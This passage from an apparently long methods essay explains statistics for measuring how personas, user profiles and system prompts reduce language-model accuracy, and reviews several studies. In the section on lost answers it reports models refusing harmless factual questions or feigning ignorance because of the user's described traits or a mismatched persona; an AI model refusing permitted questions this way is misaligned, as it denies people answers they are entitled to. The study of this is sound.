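Refusals raise the same problem in a context test. Suppose a model answers 700 questions correctly in the baseline condition. With one system prompt, it gets 70 of them wrong and never refuses, a loss of 10%. With another, it gets 20 wrong and refuses 80. If the evaluator drops the refusals, the second prompt appears better, with a loss of 3.2% (20 out of 620). If the evaluator keeps all 700 questions and counts each refusal as a lost answer, the second prompt's loss is 14.3%.

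Whether a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A doctor may prefer no answer to a wrong one, while a program that needs a value may fail either way. The evaluator can let readers decide by keeping the denominator at 700 and reporting wrong answers (2.9%) and refusals (11.4%) separately.

Unreadable replies need the same treatment, because context can change a model's formatting as well as its answers. In Han's study, the style-trained model had no unreadable replies and the safety-trained one had 148. Retraining the safety stage with two other random seeds raised the rate from 1.8% to 7.2% with one seed and 9.3% with the other. The scoring program caused some of these failures because it couldn't recognize an option letter attached directly to Korean text.

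Guessing what unreadable replies contain can introduce a new error. Han considered a convention that would have scored all 148 as counter-stereotyped, but on reading the raw text found that 42 of them did contain a choice, and that 34 of those choices were stereotyped. It is safer to recover the answer from the raw text where possible, using the same rule in both conditions, and to count the remaining failures as a separate outcome.

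How missing or unreadable replies are scored can affect the result even when there are few of them. Pan and Pan counted them as failures to respond to the edit. Dropping them lowered GLM-5.3's gap only from 7.4 to 7.1 points, but it lowered GLM-5.2's from 1.6 to 0.9, with only four such replies out of 100. Calculating the loss both ways shows whether the result depends on the scoring rule.

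## How many questions and repeat runs the estimate needs

Even with a good control, a measured loss depends partly on which questions the benchmark contains and partly on how the model happened to answer them. An evaluator has to know how much these two sources of random variation could change the result before attributing the loss to the context. Adding questions reduces both, while repeating runs reduces only the variation between runs.

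### Testing the net change

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a persona added, it loses 70 of those answers and gains 40 others, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. The 890 questions with the same result in both conditions don't contribute to the difference. If the persona has no effect, each of the other 110 is as likely to be a gain as a loss.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how uneven the split is:

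z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained) = 30 / √110 ≈ 2.9.

Fair coins would give a split at least this uneven about once in 200 tries. The usual threshold is once in 20, or a z of 1.96, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies a common correction that subtracts one from the difference before calculating z, which would lower z here to 2.8. When few answers change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. With 16 cases, as in a memory comparison discussed later, even five losses and no gains would not reach the threshold.

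An evaluator who treated 70% and 67% as scores on two separate sets of questions would get a z of only 1.4 and would probably dismiss the fall as noise. Pairing helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between questions. But the same 3-point fall is less convincing when more answers change. With 170 correct answers lost and 140 gained, z is 1.7.

The test requires the evaluator to match the two results for each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results on 5,000 questions in each condition but hadn't linked them, so it had to compare averages from three runs.

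Regression to the mean doesn't bias McNemar's test, because on average it adds as many gains as losses. But the test measures only the net change, so z is zero when the model loses 70 correct answers and gains 70.

### Intervals for conditional and excess loss

A conditional loss of 70 out of 700 is 10%, but another 700 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a loss L on n questions, its limits are

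[L + z²/2n ± z√(L(1 − L)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here they are 8.0% and 12.4%.

This interval doesn't account for regression to the mean, because any other sample of questions chosen by one correct run would also include lucky answers. In the 600/200/200 example, an evaluator would measure a loss of 50 out of 700 even if the context had no effect, with an interval of 5.5% to 9.3%. Ten times as many questions would narrow the interval to about 6.6% to 7.8%, which would make the evaluator more confident in a loss that the context didn't cause.

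The excess loss needs its own interval, which the evaluator can get by resampling questions, a method known as the bootstrap. Each question keeps its results from the selecting run, the repeat run and the context run. The evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from the full 1,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. From this resample, the evaluator selects the questions answered correctly in the selecting run and calculates the excess loss. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the excess loss values form the interval.

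In the earlier example, the model lost 50 of 700 answers on the repeat run and 70 with the context, for an excess loss of 2.9%. On average, 35 questions would be wrong only with the context and 15 only on the repeat run. The interval is then about 0.9% to 4.8%. Treating the 50 and 70 as unrelated counts would widen it to include zero.

For this simple selection rule, resampling only the 700 selected questions would give almost the same interval. Repeating the selection in each resample matters when a question's inclusion depends on the others, as it does when selecting the worst-affected tenth of a benchmark. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran simulations that weighted candidate prompts by their scores. When they repeated the weighting in every resample, their 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time.

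### Question noise and run noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. Data noise comes from testing one set of questions instead of another equally good set. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Their variances add up to the total variance. For a context test with N questions and K runs in each condition, this gives

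variance of the net change = {Var(p − q) + E[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/K} / N,

where p and q are a question's solve probabilities without and with the context. The first term in the braces is question noise, which is large when the context hurts some questions much more than others. Only the second term, run noise, shrinks as K grows.

In the example where the context lowers the solve probability on 200 borderline questions from 50% to 30%, the question term is 0.0064 and the run term is 0.092. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

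| Questions | Runs per condition | Total answers | Standard error of the net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.99 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.54 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.50 points |
| 1,000 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.25 points |

For the same number of answers, new questions improve the estimate slightly more than repeat runs do. If no new questions are available, repeat runs are almost as good in this case until run noise falls to the level of question noise.

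Wang's measurements suggest that run noise is often larger than question noise when models are compared on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from run noise was about twice that from question noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a paired test can detect a difference between two models of about 8 points with one run each, or 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs. Which noise is larger also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same.

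Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the service allowed it. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and at most 23% for any model. About 80% of the problems were either solved on all five runs or failed on all five.

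The two studies measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' figures are for a single model's score, which depends heavily on how many hard problems the benchmark contains. Most of that variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts two results on the same question. In the 600/200/200 example, unlimited runs would narrow the interval around the 70% accuracy by 13% and the interval around the net change by about 75%.

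The best number of runs per question also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues show that it is the square root of (run variance × cost of a question) / (question variance × cost of a run). If a new question costs as much as a run in both conditions, the formula gives about four runs for the net change in the example. For accuracy alone, where a run means a single answer, it gives less than one, so the evaluator should spend the whole budget on new questions.

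Other studies of single scores show the limits of repeat runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) found that 32 runs per problem on AIME24, a small set of competition problems, still left a margin of error of ±1.85 points for one model. Halving that margin would take about 128 runs per problem. Giving more runs to the problems with the most variable results reduced the variance by 13% to 34% on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and then for different wordings.

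An evaluator needs at least one repeat run to measure excess loss, however many questions there are. With two or three runs on part of the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues could estimate roughly how much of the noise came from each source.

Treating repeated answers to one question as answers to separate questions is a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs on each of 99 problems into 495 results, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for measuring performance on those 99 alone. For new problems, they resampled the problems first and then the runs within each one.

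### Net change and total changes in compressed models

Much of the recent work on paired tests concerns compression, which reduces the resources needed to run a model, usually by storing its numbers less precisely. Like the model updates described earlier, compression changes the model rather than its context, but the same arithmetic applies.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model on 25,282 questions under changes that should have had no effect, such as rerunning it or using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results changed, with no significant loss of accuracy. One form of compression changed 9.0% of the results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. Another changed 8.7% but left accuracy almost the same. The total number of changed results therefore can't show whether a model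 has become less accurate.

The total share of results that change, f, affects statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. McNemar's test needs about 7.85 × f/d² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a net change of d. If 11% of results change, that is about 960 questions for a 3-point fall and 8,600 for a 1-point fall.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, to save money. In their ten runs of MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the 12,032 questions were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time. But the reduced set missed 356 of the 2,472 results that changed under one form of compression. In a context test, dropping questions the model always answers correctly would also remove the answers that users have most reason to trust.

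*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited public results for compressed models and their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and task. The median share of results that changed was 12%, while the median net change was 2.2 points. Both versions had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but some results had changed in 128 of these. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 34 right that the original had missed.

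The fivefold ratio depends on the size of the test as well as on the compression. If 12% of the results on a 100-question test change at random, the net change is typically 2.3 points. On a larger test with the same share of changes, the net change would typically be smaller and the ratio higher.

### Why "no significant loss" is not "no loss"

A test with too few questions can miss a real loss. Suppose a model loses 12 correct answers and gains 8 on a 200-question benchmark when context is added. McNemar's z is 0.9, so the net loss isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the net change runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 2.4, so the evaluator can't rule out a serious loss.

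In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a retest, but its verdict changed on seven items. The exact test would have been significant only if all seven had changed in the same direction.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, and keeps it unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin in both directions. In the 200-question example, the interval runs from −5.7 to +1.7 points, so the test does not show equivalence with a margin of 2 points.

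Singh examined 16 published claims that compression made little or no difference. None had a margin stated in advance or publicly available question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim. Five included too little information to assess. Ten of the other 11 were based on at least as many questions as Singh's formula requires for a 2-point margin.

That formula gives too few questions. It multiplies the share of changed results by (1.645 + 0.84)² and divides by the margin squared, which is supposed to give 80% power when the true difference is zero. But the estimate has to stay clear of both limits, and with this many questions it does so only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the number of questions by 39%. MMLU would then need about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164, so more than one of the 11 evaluations may have been too small.

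The choice of margin can decide the result of an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on matched English and Korean puzzles. McNemar's test found differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them, yet all 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Someone who considers 4 points important would reject the conclusion that the scores are equivalent. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin its data would support, so readers can apply their own standard.

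Like McNemar's test, an equivalence test on accuracy measures only the net change. With 70 correct answers lost and 70 gained out of 1,000 questions, the 90% interval for the net change is about ±1.9 points, so the test passes with a 2-point margin. To show that a context does little damage, the evaluator should apply the margin to excess loss and check only the upper limit of the interval. In the example with an excess loss of 2.9%, that limit is about 4.5%.

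### Reporting the worst of 50 personas

An evaluator who tests many personas and reports the most harmful one will usually exaggerate the harm. Suppose 50 personas have no effect in the 600/200/200 example. Each would still lose an average of 50 of the 700 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 50 such results is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the worst persona appears to lose about 61 answers, or 8.7%. Subtracting the average repeat-run loss of 7.1% leaves an excess loss of 1.6 percentage points that is due to chance.

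A stricter threshold makes false alarms less likely. *Calculation and rejection diverge* uses the Holm method for its 40 tests. With 50 personas, this method compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) with 0.05/50, the next smallest with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The strongest result then needs a z of about 3.3. The earlier z of 2.9 would be convincing for a persona chosen in advance, but not for one picked because it scored worst of 50.

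Simulation can account for all the personas sharing the same questions. On each question, the evaluator shuffles the results among the baseline run and the 50 persona runs, then repeats the whole analysis and records the worst persona's loss. If many shuffles produce a worst loss as large as the real one, chance alone could explain it. Kübler and colleagues use a similar simulation to test the largest drop among several benchmarks.

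Unlike a stricter threshold, splitting the questions corrects the exaggerated size of the effect. The evaluator finds the worst persona on one half of the questions and measures its excess loss on the other half. Cross-fitting, described earlier, splits the runs in the same way, but splitting the questions also removes the exaggeration caused by which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed a remedy for developers who try many prompts and report the best score. The developer chooses a prompt using one part of the questions, measures its score on the rest, and averages the results over several random splits. In a simulation with 500 questions and equally good prompts, the best score without this remedy was too high by 1.5 points with three prompts and 4.0 points with 50. A developer who tried 50 prompts appeared to beat one who tried three 94% of the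 time. The remedy kept the error below half a point.

Their method needs a change before it can measure the worst persona. It weights every candidate by its score instead of choosing one winner. With the setting in their main experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the result is close to the average of all the candidates and would mostly hide the worst persona. Choosing a single persona in each split avoids this, but the interval must then allow for the choice varying between splits. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ignored this variation for two nearly tied candidates, their 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

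If the persona selected as worst changes from split to split, the benchmark is too small to show which is worst. The averaged loss then tends to understate the harm of the truly worst persona, because it includes losses from milder ones.

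## Personas and user profiles

A persona assigns the model a role ("You are a physician"), while a user profile describes the person asking ("I am a retiree"). Either can make the model miss questions it previously answered correctly. A model told to be a toddler may get a physics question wrong because it is playing the role, so the error can be a sign that it followed the instruction. But a user profile gives the model no reason to answer incorrectly, because the facts are the same for a retiree and a student, even if the model sensibly words its answers differently for each.

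### When the model knows who is asking

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a short description of the user before factual questions from five benchmarks. TriviaQA and SimpleQA ask for short facts, PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, TabFact asks whether a statement agrees with a table, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science test at expert level. Two classifiers removed questions that might depend on opinion. That left 439 questions from GPQA and 809 to 995 from each of the others. (The paper lists 895 for TabFact, but its accuracies fit only 995.)

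Akpinar and colleagues matched some user profiles to the question and drew others at random from a public collection. For a question about where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, the matching user was a trainee in his field and the unrelated one was an aspiring shipbroker. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. They scored every question, not just those the model had first answered correctly, and report no repeat runs. The table shows how many points each model's accuracy changed with an unrelated profile. An asterisk marks a significant change by McNemar's test.

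| Model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | PubMedQA | TabFact | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −27.6* | −7.1* | −22.1* | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −1.2 | −2.7 | −9.0* | −3.1* | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.5 | −0.1 | −9.0* | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −8.0* | −3.2* | +0.7 |
| Llama 4 | −0.7 | −2.4* | −4.3* | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −3.3* | +0.6 | −2.3 |

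Eleven of the 30 score changes are significant, and all are falls. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes, in either direction. Regression to the mean can't explain the falls, because the comparison includes every question. But these are old models, and Claude 3 Sonnet alone accounts for more than half of the net loss. PubMedQA is the only dataset on which all six models' scores clearly fall.

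Matching profiles raised PubMedQA accuracy for five of the six models, three of them significantly, so merely describing a user doesn't explain the drops in accuracy on that benchmark. But the tested model wrote each matching profile to suit the question, so the profile may contain hints and isn't a neutral control. One profile for the Aschoff question, from another part of the study, mentions German universities. A better control would be an unrelated sentence of the same length that doesn't describe the user, but the study doesn't include one.

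Some user profiles had a much larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA hardly changed with a random profile, but it fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the profile described a credulous person and to 16.0% when it described a skeptical one. The study tested many profiles, and picking the worst exaggerates the harm, but a 17-point fall on 993 questions is far too large to be explained by that selection.

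### Lost answers that aren't lost knowledge

To see how the replies had changed, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the model was right in one condition and wrong in the other. One researcher worked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the replies, each of which could have several labels.

| What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Claimed not to know the answer | 868 |
| Remarked that the question didn't suit the user | 565 |
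| Withheld the answer because of the user's supposed intent | 229 |
| Refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user | 206 |
| Refused a harmless question because of the user's traits | 65 |
| Took on the user's identity | 35 |
| Turned to ethical issues in the user's field | 33 |

In one case, the profile described a skilled safecracker and the question was which country's parliament is called the Vouli. The model had correctly answered Greece without the profile, but with it, the model refused to help with illegal activities. In another, the user was an orthodontist, and the model replied as if it were the orthodontist, saying that its knowledge was limited to dentistry. Conditional loss would count both as lost answers, although the model had shown without the profiles that it knew them.

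The counts are not shares of all lost answers, because the 2,000 cases include gains as well as losses, the labels overlap, and some answers would have changed on a repeat run anyway. The sample may also reflect Claude 3 Sonnet more than the other models.

Personas can cause refusals too. In the Wharton School trials reported in *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused questions when its persona was an expert in a different field. It refused an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually giving a lack of expertise as the reason. At that rate, its accuracy on a question it would otherwise always answer correctly would fall to 58%. A developer could fix this by rewriting the persona, but that wouldn't work if the model didn't know the answer.

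Other losses come from replies that the scoring program can't read. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested small models with 41 personas and several ways of presenting them. Qwen2.5-1.5B's error rate was 53.5% when the prompt just named the persona and 59.5% when it included an instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. Unreadable replies, which count as errors, rose from 13.2% to 25.5%. Among readable replies, accuracy was 53.6% with the bare name and 54.4% with the longer instruction. Guerra-Solano and Li conclude that unreadable replies don't explain the differences in performance, but in this comparison unreadable replies rose by more than total errors did. The readable replies may cover easier questions, so their similar accuracy doesn't prove that the longer instruction left the model's ability unchanged.

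### Do expert personas make answers less accurate?

Basil and colleagues tested six models on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and 300 from MMLU-Pro. The personas included experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child and a toddler. Each model answered each question 25 times per condition at temperature 1.0. The scores cover all the questions.

No expert persona reliably improved accuracy on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, five expert personas improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, but none helped the other five models, and nine comparisons showed significant falls. The engineering expert, for example, raised Gemini's accuracy by 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.3 to 14.8. With 7,500 answers per condition, run noise contributes a standard error of at most 0.8 points, so it doesn't explain this gain. The interval is wide mainly because the effect might differ on other questions.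 Low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy, as expected if the model plays the role.

The child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA by 9.8 points, with a p-value of 0.005. But testing three low-knowledge personas on six models involves at least 18 comparisons, for which the Holm method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0028. The trials also used a default system prompt that described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline may already have included some of the encouragement that an expert persona provides.

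#### Comparing solve probabilities question by question

With 25 runs in each condition, an evaluator can estimate how likely the model is to solve each question with and without the persona. If the model solves a question 20 times without the persona and 15 times with it, the estimates are 80% and 60%. These estimates are noisy. For a question the model solves half the time, the standard error of the difference is 14 percentage points. If the model solved every one of the 198 GPQA questions half the time and the persona had no effect, the largest apparent change on any question would typically be around 40 percentage points.

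Basil and colleagues report that personas can dramatically change performance on single questions, in both directions. To check how much of this is real, an evaluator can subtract the variance that run noise would produce:

variance of true changes = Var(p̂ − q̂) − average of [p̂(1 − p̂) + q̂(1 − q̂)] / 24,

where p̂ and q̂ are the measured solve rates without and with the persona.

The same data give the excess loss without a separate selecting run. Let k be the number of correct baseline runs on a question and m the number of correct runs with the persona. The 25 baseline runs form 25 × 24 = 600 ordered pairs, and both runs are correct in k(k − 1) of them. Each pair can serve as a selecting run and a repeat run, so

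excess loss = Σ[k(k − 1)/600 − km/625] / Σ(k/25),

summed over all questions. For the question solved 20 times and then 15 times, this gives 19.2%. Using (k/25)² in place of k(k − 1)/600 would count each run as its own repeat and exaggerate the loss. The Wharton summary gives averages across questions, and this calculation needs the counts for each one.

#### Token limits and faulty questions

In any trial of this kind, a limit on the number of tokens in a reply can cut off a model's reasoning before it gives an answer. If this happens equally often with and without the persona, it lowers both scores and slightly shrinks the difference between them. If the persona makes replies longer, the limit can create a false loss. For example, suppose a model would solve 60% of the questions with no limit, but the limit cuts off 5% of its replies without the persona and 15% with it. Accuracy would be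 57% without the persona and 51% with it, so the persona would appear to lower accuracy by 6 points. A persona that shortened replies would appear to raise accuracy.

The other fault, a benchmark question with a wrong official answer, is less likely to hide a large benefit. If 10% of the questions were faulty and a persona truly raised accuracy by 5 points, the measured gain would still be at least 4 points, even if every improvement on a faulty question counted as a loss. A token limit is therefore the more serious objection, especially for models that reason at length. An evaluator can test for it by counting the cut-off replies in each condition or repeating the trial with a higher limit. Neither fault would explain Gemini's refusals.

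#### The paper behind the headlines

Press reports in 2026, such as TechRadar's *Stop telling AI it's an expert programmer*, drew on *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). The paper's best-known result is a fall in accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% on MMLU's 14,042 questions with the shortest personas, such as "You are a mathematician." With descriptions of about 150 tokens, accuracy fell to 66.3%. Even if as many answers switched between right and wrong as the first two accuracies allow, McNemar's z would be 5.5, so sampling error doesn't explain the fall to 68.0%.

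Hu and colleagues counted the letter from A to D with the highest probability as the model's answer. This involves no random choice, so the repeat-run loss should be close to zero. But as at temperature 0, any extra words could change close decisions, and the study has no control with irrelevant text. The nearest substitute is the average over its twelve personas, which include a critic, a storyteller and a safety monitor.

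| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Persona matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not tested | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The matched personas did about as badly as the average persona, so these results don't suggest that expertise explains the drop. A persona also replaces the model's default system prompt, and removing that prompt alone lowered Llama's score by 4.4 points.

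Llama's largest drop in accuracy, from 77.3% to 21.8% in social sciences, looks like the result of a fault in the test. The lower score is below the 25% expected from guessing. With the same persona, a helpful assistant, accuracy was 68.0% in the group of miscellaneous subjects. The model may have favored one answer letter regardless of the question.

The evidence about programming is much weaker than the headline suggests. It comes from ten coding tasks that another model graded from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B's grade fell from 7.40 to 6.75 with the coding persona, but the margins of error were 0.58 and 1.0. The two R1 models, which had extra training in reasoning, got higher grades with the persona.

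Hu and colleagues also found that a safety-monitor persona helped the model refuse attempts to bypass its safety training, raising the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. Their method, PRISM, trains the model to use persona-like behavior only on requests where it seems to help. It left Qwen's MMLU accuracy at 71.7%.

### How much the result depends on the test settings

Guerra-Solano and Li asked whether a persona gives the same result when the test changes slightly. They ran five small models on 5,013 multiple-choice questions with each of the 41 personas. They used 48 settings, which combined four ways of presenting the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. Each model answered each question once per persona and setting. They define three measures, all of which compare settings while keeping the persona the same:

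- Performance instability is the average absolute difference in accuracy between two settings. They calculate it for each persona over all pairs of settings, then average over personas.
- Outcome instability measures how much each persona's rank varies. In each setting, they rank the personas by accuracy and calculate the standard deviation of the personas' accuracies. They then take the standard deviation of each persona's rank across settings, giving more weight to settings where the accuracies differ more. They average this over personas and multiply it by the average spread of accuracies.
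- Question instability is one minus the number of questions answered correctly in every setting divided by the number answered correctly in at least one, averaged over personas.

Qwen2.5-14B averaged 73.7% accuracy with a performance instability of only 1.6 points, but its question instability was 52.8%. Llama 3.2 1B had a question instability of 99.96%, so there was almost no question it answered correctly in every setting.

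Chance can produce much of this. Suppose we run the earlier 600/200/200 model under 48 settings that have no effect. It answers 600 questions correctly every time and nearly all of the 200 borderline ones at least once, so question instability is 25%. With only two settings, it would be 13%. If the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 9% chance of answering it correctly in all 48 runs.

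Adding settings can't lower this measure, because each new setting can only remove questions from the first group or add them to the second. For Qwen2.5-14B, the measure was 32.1% with 12 settings, 47.7% with 27 and 52.8% with all 48. Scores from studies with different numbers of settings are therefore not comparable. Without repeat runs, it also isn't clear how much of the instability the settings caused.

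These measures also don't show how a persona affects a model. Instability was similar across categories of persona, including one made up of the persona "a human" and the case with no persona. The wording of the question mattered more than the persona or the temperature. The best and worst personas changed between settings, so results from a single prompt format are weak evidence that one persona is best.

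### More expertise and less obedience in the same reply

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a persona improves one part of a reply while damaging another. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, using real chat requests in which a user had given the model a role. They made a second version of each request without the role and added the same format rules to both, such as a sentence limit or a ban on commas. Eight models answered about 1,340 of these pairs, and a language model playing the user continued each conversation for up to five turns. A program checked the format rules, and a language model used checklists to score the content from 1 to 5.

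| Model | Expert depth, without and with role | Format rules followed, without and with role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24, then 4.20 | 84.5%, then 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45, then 3.83 | 78.4%, then 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28, then 3.80 | 89.4%, then 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26, then 3.25 | 74.9%, then 58.0% |

In one example, a model was asked to write a short guideline on heart failure. Without a role, it followed the format rules but gave generic advice. When given the role of a cardiologist, it gave more expert advice but broke the format rules and added an unsupported reference. A single score for the whole reply could hide both the better advice and the new errors.

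The evidence is stronger for the loss of format-following than for the gain in expertise. The loss appeared in all eight models, didn't depend on a judge's opinion, and hardly changed when Ji and colleagues adjusted for reply length. Qwen's gain in expertise fell from 0.97 to 0.46 points among replies of similar length. When other models judged 200 pairs of Qwen's replies, the gain was 0.28 by GPT-5.4's scores and only 0.05 by Claude Opus 4.8's.

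The study has no repeat runs and no control with an irrelevant phrase in place of the role. The format results are also odd, because the eight models followed the rules 75% to 89% of the time without a role, but all fell to between 52% and 60% with one. The roles may conflict with particular rules regardless of the model, or the researchers may have made a mistake when preparing the prompts. Results for each prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

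### What the published accuracies can settle

These studies don't report conditional loss, and their accuracies give only a range for it.

| Comparison | Accuracy without and with context | Possible conditional loss |
|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues: Claude 3 Sonnet, TriviaQA, unrelated profile | 87.6%, then 60.0% | 32% to 46% |
| Same study: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TriviaQA, unrelated profile | 92.8%, then 92.3% | 0.5% to 8% |
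| Same study: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SimpleQA, unrelated profile | 31.5%, then 31.4% | 0.3% to 100% |
| Hu and colleagues: MMLU, short expert persona | 71.6%, then 68.0% | 5% to 45% |
| Ji and colleagues: GPT-5.4, format rules, role added | 78.4%, then 58.3% | 26% to 53% |

Part of each loss could also occur on a repeat run, but the net drops in score are still convincing for unrelated profiles on PubMedQA and for roles on format rules. For the models that Basil and colleagues tested, the evidence also supports the claim that expert personas don't reliably improve factual accuracy, unless a token limit hid the benefit. It doesn't support the stronger claim that expertise itself does harm, because unrelated personas lowered MMLU accuracy about as much.

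Readers can't tell from these figures how many correct answers each model lost, or what share of those losses were refusals. To show this, researchers would need to publish the number of correct, wrong, refused and unreadable replies to each question in each condition.

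## System prompts and extra instructions

Developers usually put a persona in the system prompt, but operating instructions dominate the text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) found this in 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 companies, which gave less space to statements of values and rules about refusing. Operating instructions may set the length of a reply, its format or the tools to use. They don't change the correct answer to a question, so an evaluator can test whether they make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

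### Constraints taken from the model's own answers

A test of this kind has to avoid instructions that make the task harder or impossible. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, do this by using only constraints that the model's own correct answer already met. Their measure, SUSTAINSCORE, is the retention on the baseline-correct set. They calculate it in three steps:

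1. The model attempts every task at temperature 0, and the researchers keep only the tasks it solves.
2. They extract five constraints from each correct answer, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure. Programs extract the first two kinds, and another language model writes the other three.
3. They add the five constraints to the task in random order and run the model again. The score depends only on whether the model still solves the task, not on whether it obeys the constraints.

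The researchers checked 200 constraints by hand, and 195 matched the answer they came from. The tasks were 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and 314 programming tasks. (The paper gives 319 for programming, but its parts add up to 314.)

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs under constraints that included writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". The model correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

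The table shows retention for five of the 21 models, next to their scores on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Multi-hop | Code | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.4% | 92.2% | 62.4% | 92.1% | 82.3% |
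| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average of all 21 models. GPT-4.1 mini scored almost as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, which measures instruction following, yet it lost about half of its correct programs. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has a much lower IFEval score and lost only 8%. A high score for following instructions therefore doesn't show that a model can follow them and still solve the task.

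### How much of the loss needs no constraint

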